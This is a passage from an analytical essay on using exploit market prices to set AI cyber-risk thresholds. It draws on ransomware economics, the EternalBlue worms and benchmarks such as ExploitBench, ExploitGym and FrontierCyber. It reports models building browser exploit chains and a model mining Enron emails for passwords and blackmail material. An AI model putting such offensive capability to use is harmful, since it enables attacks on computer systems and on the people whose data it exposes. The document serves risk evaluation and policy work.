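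Access to a company's network is also for sale. SANS, a security training organisation, cites an average asking price of about $671 in 2025 from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* reports an average of just over $2,700 for late 2024 from the security company Rapid7. Rapid7's average for the second half of 2025 was $113,275, but a few very expensive listings caused most of the increase. DarkOwl's *What Is Your Data Worth?* estimates that typical access still sells for hundreds to a few thousand dollars.

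These prices limit what a ransomware group should pay for an exploit. Suppose a zero-day would let a group into 100 companies. In Verizon's data, 31 percent of ransomware victims paid, and the median payment was $139,875. If 31 of the 100 companies each paid that amount, the group would take in about $4.3 million. But if it could buy access to the same 100 companies for $2,700 each, it should pay no more than $270,000 for the exploit, or about a sixteenth of that income.

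The limit is higher if access to those companies isn't for sale. The income could also be higher, since Sophos (2026) found that 48 percent of organisations paid when attackers had encrypted their data. Criminals sometimes use valuable zero-days. In 2025 a group claiming links to the Cl0p extortion brand stole documents from many organisations through a flaw in Oracle's business software, and Mandiant found evidence that it did so before a fix existed. A group planning a campaign like that could sensibly pay much more than $270,000.

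The price of access is also a poor measure of the criminals' gain. ThreatCluster (2026) quotes Chainalysis figures showing that people who sell access received at least $14 million in traceable cryptocurrency in 2025, compared with $820 million in ransoms. That is less than two cents per dollar of ransom. The true share is uncertain because some groups break in themselves and some payments are untraceable. But the sellers evidently earn little compared with their customers, most likely because so many sellers compete.

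### Small targets that become worth attacking

AI could also make attacks profitable that nobody would have paid for before. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, start from a simple equation for a criminal who wants money:

*value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit*

A program with 10,000 users is usually easier to break than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so criminals have concentrated on popular software. They have also treated all victims alike, because finding out what each one would pay most to protect took too much human work. AI can reduce the cost of an exploit and raise the profit per victim.

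Suppose that attackers can make $1 per user on average, and that an exploit costs $1 million for the popular program and $20,000 for the small one:

| Attack | Income | Cost of exploit | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular program, 10 million users | $10,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $9,000,000 |
| Small program, 10,000 users | $10,000 | $20,000 | −$10,000 |
| Small program, AI builds the exploit | $10,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 |
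| Small program, AI also tailors the extortion | $50,000 | $1,000 | $49,000 |

A group that used AI-built exploits to attack 1,000 small programs would make $9 million, as much as it would from attacking the popular one. No buyer would pay more than $10,000 for any of the 1,000 exploits, because each would bring in only that much, so a threshold set at exploits worth $1 million would miss them all.

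Carlini and colleagues tested the tailoring by giving language models half a million emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. A model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95 percent of what it flagged was correct. An ordinary search tool found slightly more than 300, with just under 70 percent correct. A model working without human help also found evidence of an executive's affair, which a blackmailer could use. The search tool cost $1.50 to run and the cheapest models cost $60 to $100, so in 2025 the extra passwords were worth finding only if each brought in more than about 40 cents.

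Carlini and colleagues assumed that models were still worse than experts at finding and exploiting flaws. Models have since broken current browsers and operating systems, which lowers the cost of attacking popular software too. This doesn't undermine the argument about small programs, which are even easier to attack. The income is more doubtful, because blackmailing thousands of people separately means thousands of negotiations and payments, and each gives the police another chance to catch the blackmailer.

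The breach data offer little evidence of such attacks so far. Verizon found that attackers mostly used AI to build malware for well-known techniques, and that less than 2.5 percent of cases involved uncommon ones. Its researchers blamed the rise in exploitation more on slow patching than on AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). But the data end in November 2025, before the strongest hacking models appeared.

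### The exploit that cost its users nothing

Governments and criminals can at least compare what they gain with a price. A saboteur who wants to wipe a country's computers may gain no money, so what they would pay depends on their budget and how much they want the damage. They might also pay nothing, as in the two most expensive cyberattacks on record.

In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers said it had stolen hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). It asked $560 million for them and received bids of about $1,000. In January 2017 it offered individual tools for hundreds of thousands of dollars, again with little success. That April it published several more for free, including EternalBlue, an exploit that could give an attacker full control of a Windows computer over a network without the user clicking anything.

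Halstead and Righetti estimate that an exploit like EternalBlue would be worth around $10 million today. The low bids in the Shadow Brokers' 2016 auction don't contradict this, because the group hadn't revealed that it had EternalBlue. Bidders also didn't know which tools they would get, couldn't recover their money if they lost, and risked attracting police attention.

Within about two months, North Korea and Russia had each used EternalBlue, without having to buy it, in a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer on its own. North Korea's WannaCry encrypted files for ransom, while Russia's NotPetya displayed a fake ransom demand and destroyed data.

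| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Computers infected | about 230,000 | about 670,000 |
| Estimated economic damage | $1–4 billion | $3–10 billion |

Halstead and Righetti consider many published damage figures unreliable and favour about $10 billion for NotPetya. Their estimate relies mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, which added up losses of $1.8 billion at eight companies and a $7.3 billion fall in revenue at firms that depended on them. The study may overstate the damage, because some lost sales probably went to competitors. But it left out governments and Ukrainian companies, even though about three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine, so the total may instead be too low. A cruder method, based on a Ukrainian minister's estimate, gives only $2.6 billion.

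Very few of WannaCry's victims paid the ransom, so the attackers' income was tiny compared with the damage. A criminal looking to buy EternalBlue to profit from WannaCry should have offered very little for it. By contrast, a phone exploit priced at $5 million may expose a few dozen people's messages and cause almost no measurable economic loss.

The harm from EternalBlue also depended on who had it. The NSA had used it for spying for at least five years before the leak. The worms later used the same exploit, so no one could have predicted the damage from its technical difficulty.

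Both worms could have done much more damage. WannaCry contained a check that let a researcher stop most of the damage after seven hours, and its makers could have left the check out. NotPetya's makers designed it to hit Ukraine. Microsoft had also released a patch for the flaw one to two months before the attacks. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the worst versions of these worms could have caused about $100 billion in damage in 2017. They put the upper limit today at roughly $150 billion, partly because modern security software would detect a worm sooner.

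Even NotPetya's damage was far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. California's SB 53 uses a much lower figure of $1 billion, which WannaCry reached by Halstead and Righetti's estimate. Exploit and bounty prices can't be used to determine which of these levels a developer should use.

### GovAI's model of AI-enabled worms

Halstead and Righetti also tried to estimate how much more damage worms would cause if AI made the necessary exploits easier to build. They call such an exploit "elite" if it works over a network without any action by the victim, gains at least an administrator's control, and threatens more than 10 million systems. For each type of attacker, their model asks:

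1. whether the attacker could build an elite exploit;
2. whether they could do the rest of the work, such as making the worm spread and damage data;
3. whether they would be willing to release it;
4. how much damage it would cause.

The table gives the authors' own estimates for the first two questions, with a year to do the work:

| Attacker | Chance of building an elite exploit | Chance of doing the rest |
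|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0% | 1% |
| Lone professional | 0.1% | 8% |
| Ten experienced hackers | 6% | 33% |
| State team of 100 | 33% | 100% |
| State team of 1,000 | 95% | 100% |

For a lone professional, the exploit is by far the harder part. Multiplying the two estimates gives a 0.008 percent chance of completing both parts. If AI allowed a quarter of such hackers to build elite exploits, as in the scenario that Halstead and Righetti study, and nothing else changed, the chance would rise to 2 percent, or 250 times as high.

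That result depends heavily on the 8 percent. The median cybersecurity expert in the survey gave lone professionals roughly no chance of doing the rest of the work, while the median for people with strong forecasting records was 7 percent. If the experts are right, better exploits alone would hardly help lone hackers. Only four experts answered this part of the survey, so their median is weak evidence.

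Willingness is also hard to judge. From 1998 to 2005, individuals regularly released worms, sometimes just to show off. But the criminals who built the Conficker worm infected millions of computers and never used it for a major attack, apparently because they feared prosecution.

Halstead and Righetti assume that anyone can download the model and use it without safeguards. In this scenario, expected damage from the first major worm rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. They also asked experts and forecasters directly for the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. The median expert's estimate rose about 3.5-fold, to 41 percent, and the median forecaster's tripled to 15 percent.

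Respondents' estimates of total damage were higher. The median expert expected $15 billion a year without the new AI ability and $67 billion with it, and the median forecaster expected $10 billion and $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti don't believe the $15 billion and $10 billion figures, because major worms have caused only about $1 billion of damage a year since 2009. The increases may be informative even if the starting points are too high.

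They ran the survey between July 2025 and January 2026, when models were still weak at building exploits. They now say it is hard to rule out that a model like Mythos would give lone hackers the ability described in their scenario if anyone could download it without safeguards.

In this analysis, Halstead and Righetti use exploit prices as evidence of difficulty. They reason that if states pay millions for elite exploits, even states must find them hard to make. They estimate damage separately, from infections, lost revenue and past attacks.

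Brokers offer $1 million to $9 million for elite exploits, and they pay extra for several features that a worm also needs, such as working without a click. High prices can therefore help identify exploits that could cause a disaster. But a worm also has to spread quickly without detection, which a phone exploit might not manage. Halstead and Righetti think that security systems could notice infected phones sending messages in bulk.

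### A 20 percent rise in ordinary cybercrime

AI could also cause severe harm through many small crimes, with no single disaster. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reviewed 27 estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. It then made a new estimate from surveys of victims in Britain and the United States and from worldwide spending on security:

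| Cost | Per year |
|---|---|
| Direct losses of individuals | about $200 billion |
| Losses and response costs of businesses | about $200 billion |
| Additional spending on defence | about $100 billion |
| Total | about $500 billion |

If AI increased this total by 20 percent, it would add $100 billion a year. GovAI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion for the current total, so the increase needed to add $100 billion could range from 10 to 100 percent. The data are too poor to detect such a rise directly, and AI could also reduce the total by helping defenders.

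Much of this harm doesn't require an expensive exploit, or any exploit. GovAI includes internet-enabled fraud, in which a criminal may only need to persuade someone to send money. An AI model that made fraud 20 percent more effective might be unable to build an exploit that a broker would buy.

Whether such harm should trigger a capability threshold depends on how a developer defines severe harm. GovAI notes that companies' safety frameworks usually focus on single events. A definition limited to single attacks would exclude a million extra frauds, even if together they cost more than NotPetya did.

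### Factories and hospitals

Exploits for industrial and medical equipment have few obvious buyers. A spy who wants someone's messages has no use for an exploit against an infusion pump. A criminal who wants to stop a factory can often do it by encrypting its ordinary computers. The main buyer would be someone who wanted to damage the equipment itself, such as a state preparing for war, and that state might have its own staff write the exploit.

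Well-known price lists reflect this lack of demand. *Confirmed Historical Prices* gives prices from the 2012 Forbes chart and Zerodium's first list, from 2015, for phones, browsers, office programs and desktop operating systems. It has no entries from either list for industrial control systems or medical devices, and Crowdfense's top offers in 2024 didn't include them either. States may buy exploits for them privately, but there seems to be no public price for calibrating a threshold.

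Attackers already reach these organisations through ordinary software. In Verizon's data, attackers got in through exploits in 38 percent of breaches at manufacturers and 20 percent in healthcare. WannaCry disrupted English hospitals by infecting their Windows computers. One study estimated that it cost hospitals and specialist clinics £5.9 million, while the British health department estimated £92 million for the whole health service. Halstead and Righetti's damage totals cover economic costs but not effects on health, so a delayed operation adds little to them unless it costs someone money.

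Building an exploit may be only a small part of the work of attacking the equipment itself. Halstead and Righetti think attacks on critical infrastructure require a much broader range of skills than worms do. An attacker who gains control of a power station's computers still has to know which commands would cause lasting damage. So even if such exploits had a price, that price would be a poor guide to how close a model was to being able to cause a blackout.

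### Harm that damage totals leave out

A good objection to comparing phone exploits with worms is that surveillance and espionage can do grave harm without causing much economic damage. A government can use spyware to find a dissident's sources, or steal secrets that help it in a war. Halstead and Righetti deliberately exclude espionage and geopolitical harm from their totals. They give the example of China's 2015 hack of the US Office of Personnel Management, which exposed security clearance data on millions of Americans. The US cybersecurity agency found a cost estimate of $760 million for the hack, less than for WannaCry, but that figure can't measure what a rival intelligence service could learn from the files.

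Court awards can miss this harm too. In 2025 an American jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation from NSO, plus a much larger punitive sum that a judge later cut to $4 million. The compensation covered WhatsApp's own losses, not what NSO's customers did to the people they spied on. A Greek wiretapping case over the Predator spyware, in which a court convicted four people, had 87 named victims.

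This reply shows that a developer shouldn't dismiss an expensive phone exploit just because it does little economic damage. A developer that cared about political surveillance would have good reason to test whether its model could build one. But preventing surveillance is a different aim from preventing severe harm as OpenAI defines it. Spyware could contribute to thousands of deaths, for example in a war or a campaign of repression, but the developer couldn't judge how likely that was from the exploit's price.

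Prices are also a poor way to rank the harm from espionage. A leak in 2024 revealed that i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, had charged $55,000 for breaking into Vietnam's economy ministry. In 2016, NSO charged buyers $115,000 per phone for hacking the first ten phones. Stealing a ministry's files could harm a country far more than reading one person's messages, but it cost the buyer less than half as much, perhaps because the ministry was easier to break into.

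## What part prices can play in a threshold

Exploit prices roughly indicate how difficult an exploit is to develop, but they are a poor measure of how much harm it could do. An AI developer still needs some way to decide when a model is dangerous, so prices should be judged against the other methods available.

### Measuring how far a model gets

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the work of building an exploit into 16 abilities, grouped in five tiers. The model receives a known flaw in Chrome's V8 engine and the patch that fixed it. It then has 300 turns, each with some thinking and one tool use. A program checks each ability and changes the details between checks so that the model can't pass by copying an answer.

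The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each tier at least once in three runs.

| Tier | What the model must do | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reach the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | Trigger the flaw, for example with a crash | 37 | 27 | 24 | 16 |
| 3 | Gain some control over memory inside V8's own sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
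| 2 | Get at memory outside that sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Run its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test that counted only crashes would have put GPT-5.5 fairly close to Mythos, with 27 flaws to 37, but the gap is much larger at the higher tiers. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a study of agents that give up too early, therefore reports the top two tiers as a separate score.

Price data would add nothing to this ranking, because Google's v8CTF programme offers the same $10,000 for a working exploit of any of the 41 flaws and nothing for a partial one. The test does provide a production cost. Mythos's runs cost $204 each on average, so all 123 cost about $25,000, or about $1,400 for each flaw on which Mythos ran its own code.

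Someone still has to decide which tier is dangerous and on how many flaws a model must reach it. A model that reaches the top tier controls roughly one browser tab and would need another exploit to escape the browser's sandbox. Lee and Brumley also don't test whether an exploit avoids detection or works on an unknown version, and they warn against reading the scores as the success rate of real attacks.

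The test has also stopped being useful for the strongest models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 percent and Astra scored 100 percent, so a model better than Astra can't score higher. OpenAI reports that on its replacement set of 20 newer flaws, Astra scored 39.0 percent and Sol 5.5 percent. The newer flaws may be harder, but such a large drop supports OpenAI's suspicion that training data had inflated the old scores.

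### Counting exploits across different software

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of software. It has 898 tasks, of which 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. The version OpenAI used for Astra had 29 fewer tasks. The model has two hours for each task. The researchers ran the tasks with standard defences off, then turned the defences on and reran the tasks that each model had solved.

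| Model and defences | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, off | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| Mythos Preview, on | 25 | 17 | 3 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5, off | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.5, on | 10 | 3 | 8 | 21 |

Mythos solved more tasks overall, but GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel, which Wang and colleagues consider an especially strong sign of advanced ability. A single count of solved tasks hides this difference. Tasks could in principle be weighted by bounty. Google has paid a base reward of $21,337 for a kernel exploit and $10,000 for a V8 exploit. At those rates, and leaving out ordinary programs, GPT-5.5's total with defences off is about $739,000, compared with $636,000 for Mythos. With defences on, Mythos leads by $234,000 to $201,000.

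Those weights reasonably give kernel exploits more credit, but Google chose the exact ratio for its own purposes. Reporting results separately for the three kinds of software would show the same strengths without relying on that ratio.

Better models could still score higher on ExploitGym. OpenAI reports scores of 42.4 percent for Astra and 30.3 percent for Sol. The models in the original study together solved 239 tasks, or 27 percent, though OpenAI may have used different settings. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. A threshold of 80 percent might therefore be impossible for any model to reach.

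### Testing models on real products

ExploitBench and ExploitGym both give the model a known flaw. In Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the model instead attacks a real product, such as a phone or a database, with a goal but no hint about where to look. This is closer to what a zero-day hunter does. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks down the results by how difficult Irregular expected each challenge to be:

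| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, and Sol's success rate rose slightly with each level up to Hard. The expected difficulty therefore predicted these two models' results poorly. Expert ratings are the obvious alternative to prices for ranking targets, but they evidently have some of the same problems.

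Irregular rates other challenges more formally, using a difficulty score called SOLVE, and defines difficulty levels as ranges of that score. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the score from finding and exploiting flaws to skills such as avoiding detection and deceiving people. Prices could be used to check such ratings. If experts rated a target Medium while several brokers offered $2 million for it, the experts should review their rating. But many targets have no price. Astra found a flaw that let a phone app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them, and no well-known price list covers that kind of flaw.

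The zero success rate at Elite level is also weak evidence, because there were only seven challenges at that level. A model with a one in ten chance of solving each would fail all seven 48 percent of the time. The targets' defences also need checking, because Irregular disabled the content sandbox in the browser that Astra exploited, even though it describes FrontierCyber's targets as keeping their normal protections.

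### What the model adds

The Frontier Model Forum finds that most developers worry about models that help a novice do an expert's work and models that carry out a whole attack by themselves. It recommends gathering evidence from several tests, including attack planning, finding zero-days, writing malware and attacking a hardened target, because no single result is likely to be conclusive. It doesn't say how much evidence is enough.

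A developer can test whether a model helps novices by running a controlled trial in which some people use the model and others use only ordinary tools. Exploit prices can't be used to measure this, because an exploit sells for the same amount whether a novice or an expert made it.

Prices are more useful when evaluators measure what a model adds to what a particular attacker already has, as CSIS recommends. An evaluator specifies the harmful outcome and the attacker, then asks which obstacle the model removes, how much faster or easier the attack becomes, what obstacles remain, and whether the model also helps defenders. Prices can show what the attacker could already buy. If the $60,000 advertisement for an exclusive Fortinet exploit was genuine, a model that makes the same exploit for $5,000 would save a criminal $55,000.

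For the most expensive exploits, though, the saving understates what the model adds. Brokers sell mostly to governments, so a criminal with $3 million may be unable to buy a Chrome chain, but a model could provide one. The evaluator therefore needs to know who can buy an exploit as well as what it costs.

### Thresholds based on attackers' costs

Other companies besides Magic have tried to define danger as a fall in costs. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had a cyber level for models that cut the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. By version 3.0, later that year, Google had replaced this with the "additional expected harm" wording it still uses. OpenAI's 2023 framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key hacking tasks. Jackson and colleagues note that OpenAI later dropped this measure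 for unknown reasons.

A threshold defined by cost is easier to test than one defined by a phrase like "significant help", but a cost ratio doesn't reflect who can afford the exploit. A tenfold cut from $1,000 to $100 would change very little, since almost any attacker could already pay $1,000.

Budget classes would help set a threshold by showing when a fall in an exploit's cost puts it within reach of more attackers. RAND's 2024 study of how to protect AI models from theft sorts attackers into five classes by staff, time and money. The budgets are up to $1,000 for a hobbyist, $10,000 for a lone professional, $1 million for a group of ten, $10 million for a team of 100, and $1 billion for a team of 1,000. Cutting the cost of an exploit tenfold, from $3 million to $300,000, would bring it within reach of the group of ten. A tenfold cut from $900,000 to $90,000 would not bring it within reach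 of another class, because the group of ten could already afford it and the lone professional still could not.

Price data can help estimate what an exploit cost before the model was available if the attacker would have bought it. If the attacker would have built it, the model's developer needs production costs instead. In both cases, the attacker's budget has to cover the whole attack, so an attacker with $1 million can't spend all of it on the exploit.

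### Combining uncertain evidence

Jackson and colleagues object to treating a threshold as a line that a model either has or hasn't crossed, because the evidence is always uncertain. They propose a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities affect others. To build one, researchers break a threshold into quantities they can estimate, such as how well a model writes malicious code and how much an attack can grow without more people. They assign probabilities using test results, records of past attacks and expert opinion. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates those connected to it.

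This suits price data well, because the network can treat a price as one uncertain clue among several. A $3 million offer would raise the probability that a target is hard to break, by a lot if only hard targets attracted such offers and by less if a target's popularity alone could explain them. Other evidence, such as how long experts took to break the target, could outweigh the price.

The method still relies on experts to supply many of the probabilities, and someone has to keep revising the network as attacks change. Jackson and colleagues worked through only phishing in any detail, and there are far more data on phishing than on browser exploits. They also think society should decide when risk becomes intolerable, although the network could estimate that risk.

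### From a browser test to a verdict

The methods work better together. Suppose a developer tests a new model on the current official version of Chrome, with every protection switched on. The model makes 40 separate attempts without human help. Each attempt costs $4,000 in computing and $500 for an expert to check the result. Eight attempts produce an exploit chain that escapes the sandbox, and six of those chains work on at least 18 of 20 freshly set-up machines.

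The developer uses market prices only to decide whether exploiting Chrome is hard enough to count toward the threshold. In 2024, before models could do much of the work of developing exploits, Chrome was one of six targets for which Crowdfense offered more than $1 million. The developer therefore puts Chrome in the top difficulty group.

The model produced a reliable exploit chain in six of 40 attempts, or 15 percent. The 40 attempts cost $180,000 in total, or $30,000 per reliable chain. With so few successes, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from 7 to 29 percent, which would put the cost per reliable chain between about $15,000 and $64,000.

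XBOW's estimate of $360,000 to $540,000 for a human team can serve as the baseline for a threshold set at a tenfold cost reduction. The model meets that threshold at $30,000, where it cuts the cost by a factor of 12 to 18, but not at $64,000, where the factor is six to eight. The developer would need more attempts to be sure whether the model meets it.

Judged by RAND's budget classes, however, the model hasn't changed who can attack Chrome. A group of ten with $1 million could already have paid a human team, and a lone professional with $10,000 still can't afford the model's exploit chain. But the group no longer has to find four people with very rare skills. Budget classes don't measure that change, so the developer has to allow for it when estimating harm.

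The developer estimates that if it released the model without safeguards, ten more criminal groups a year would use chains like this. It estimates that each group would have a 50 percent chance of running a successful campaign that costs victims $100 million, and a 0.5 percent chance of causing a $50 billion disaster, such as destroying data on millions of computers through a popular website.

- Ordinary campaigns: 10 × 0.5 × $100 million = $500 million a year.
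- Disasters: 10 × 0.005 × $50 billion = $2.5 billion a year.

The total is $3 billion a year in additional expected damage. If the developer has committed to stronger safeguards above $1 billion, it must apply them.

All the harm figures are invented, and the verdict depends heavily on the assumed chance of a disaster. If that chance were 0.05 percent instead, the total would fall to $750 million, below the limit. Nobody could estimate such a small chance to within a factor of ten, and exploit prices would not make the estimate more certain. A cautious developer would probably apply the safeguards anyway, much as OpenAI acted on Astra when it could not rule out that the model was Critical.

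This result also covers only one browser. To decide whether the model can break "many" hardened systems, as OpenAI's definition requires, the developer would have to repeat the test on other targets.

### The same model judged by price alone

Now suppose the developer's only rule is that a model is dangerous if it can make an exploit that sells for at least $1 million. This rule also classifies the model as tested as dangerous, since a Chrome chain is listed at $3 million. With small changes to the example, the two methods would give different results.

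| Case | Verdict by price alone | Verdict by the fuller assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The model as tested | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| The same model, after the chain's price falls to $400,000 | Not dangerous | Probably dangerous |
| A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts | Dangerous | Little added danger for now |
| A model that makes only n-day exploits, worth $10,000 each | Not dangerous | Depends on how many victims haven't installed the patches |

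In the second case, the developer should lower its estimate of harm only if the price fell because criminals already had another model that could build the chain. Releasing this model would then add fewer than ten new groups.

In the third case, each chain would cost $4.5 million on average, more than the $3 million list price. The success still matters because it shows that the model can sometimes do the work, and a slightly better model might do it cheaply. It would be sensible to test again soon, but the price rule would treat this model exactly like one that succeeded every time.

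### Is price one-way evidence?

The developer could use prices more modestly, on the principle that making an expensive exploit suggests strong ability, while making only cheap ones doesn't show that a model is safe. The second part has good support, because cheap n-day exploits can do a lot of damage and a model may be capable of more than it does in a test.

Opus 4.7 solved only 7 ExploitGym tasks, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 often gave up early after deciding that a flaw couldn't be exploited. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos six hours instead of two, it was still solving new tasks after the two-hour mark. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, and those refusals aren't evidence of whether it could have done them.

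The test set-up can also hide a model's ability. When Lee and Brumley added prompts that encouraged models to keep going, GPT-5.5 reached the third tier on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8. With OpenAI's own coding tool, GPT-5.5 exploited one flaw to run its own code, which it had never done in the standard set-up, and the average run cost a fifth as much.

A model's failure to make expensive exploits is some evidence that it is weak. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its model is strong enough to worry about. It expects a strong model to break an expensive target in 60 percent of tests like the one it plans, and a weak model in 2 percent. If the model succeeds, the probability that it is strong rises to 97 percent. If it fails, the probability falls to 29 percent, which is still too high to be reassuring.

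Failure on a better test is more informative. If the developer gives the model more time, good tools and many attempts, so that a strong model would succeed in 95 percent of tests, a failure reduces the probability that the model is strong to about 5 percent. The developer can learn this only by testing the model on expensive targets. If a model has made only cheap exploits because nobody tested it on anything harder, it could be strong or weak.

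The first part of the principle also has exceptions. An expensive exploit is weak evidence of ability if the model found the answer in its training data, a person did the hardest part, or the tested version lacked an important defence. The price may also reflect heavy demand for an exploit that is fairly easy to make, or predate free tools that can do the same work. If such problems let a weak model pass 30 percent of the time, a success in the first test would raise the probability only to 67 percent.

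Developers can reduce most of these problems by using recent flaws and official software versions, recording human help, and repeating the test. The threshold then depends mostly on the test results, and the price only helps to choose the target. Even a thorough test on targets with high exploit prices can't show that a model is harmless, because a model that fails against a current iPhone may still be able to break into thousands of unpatched servers.
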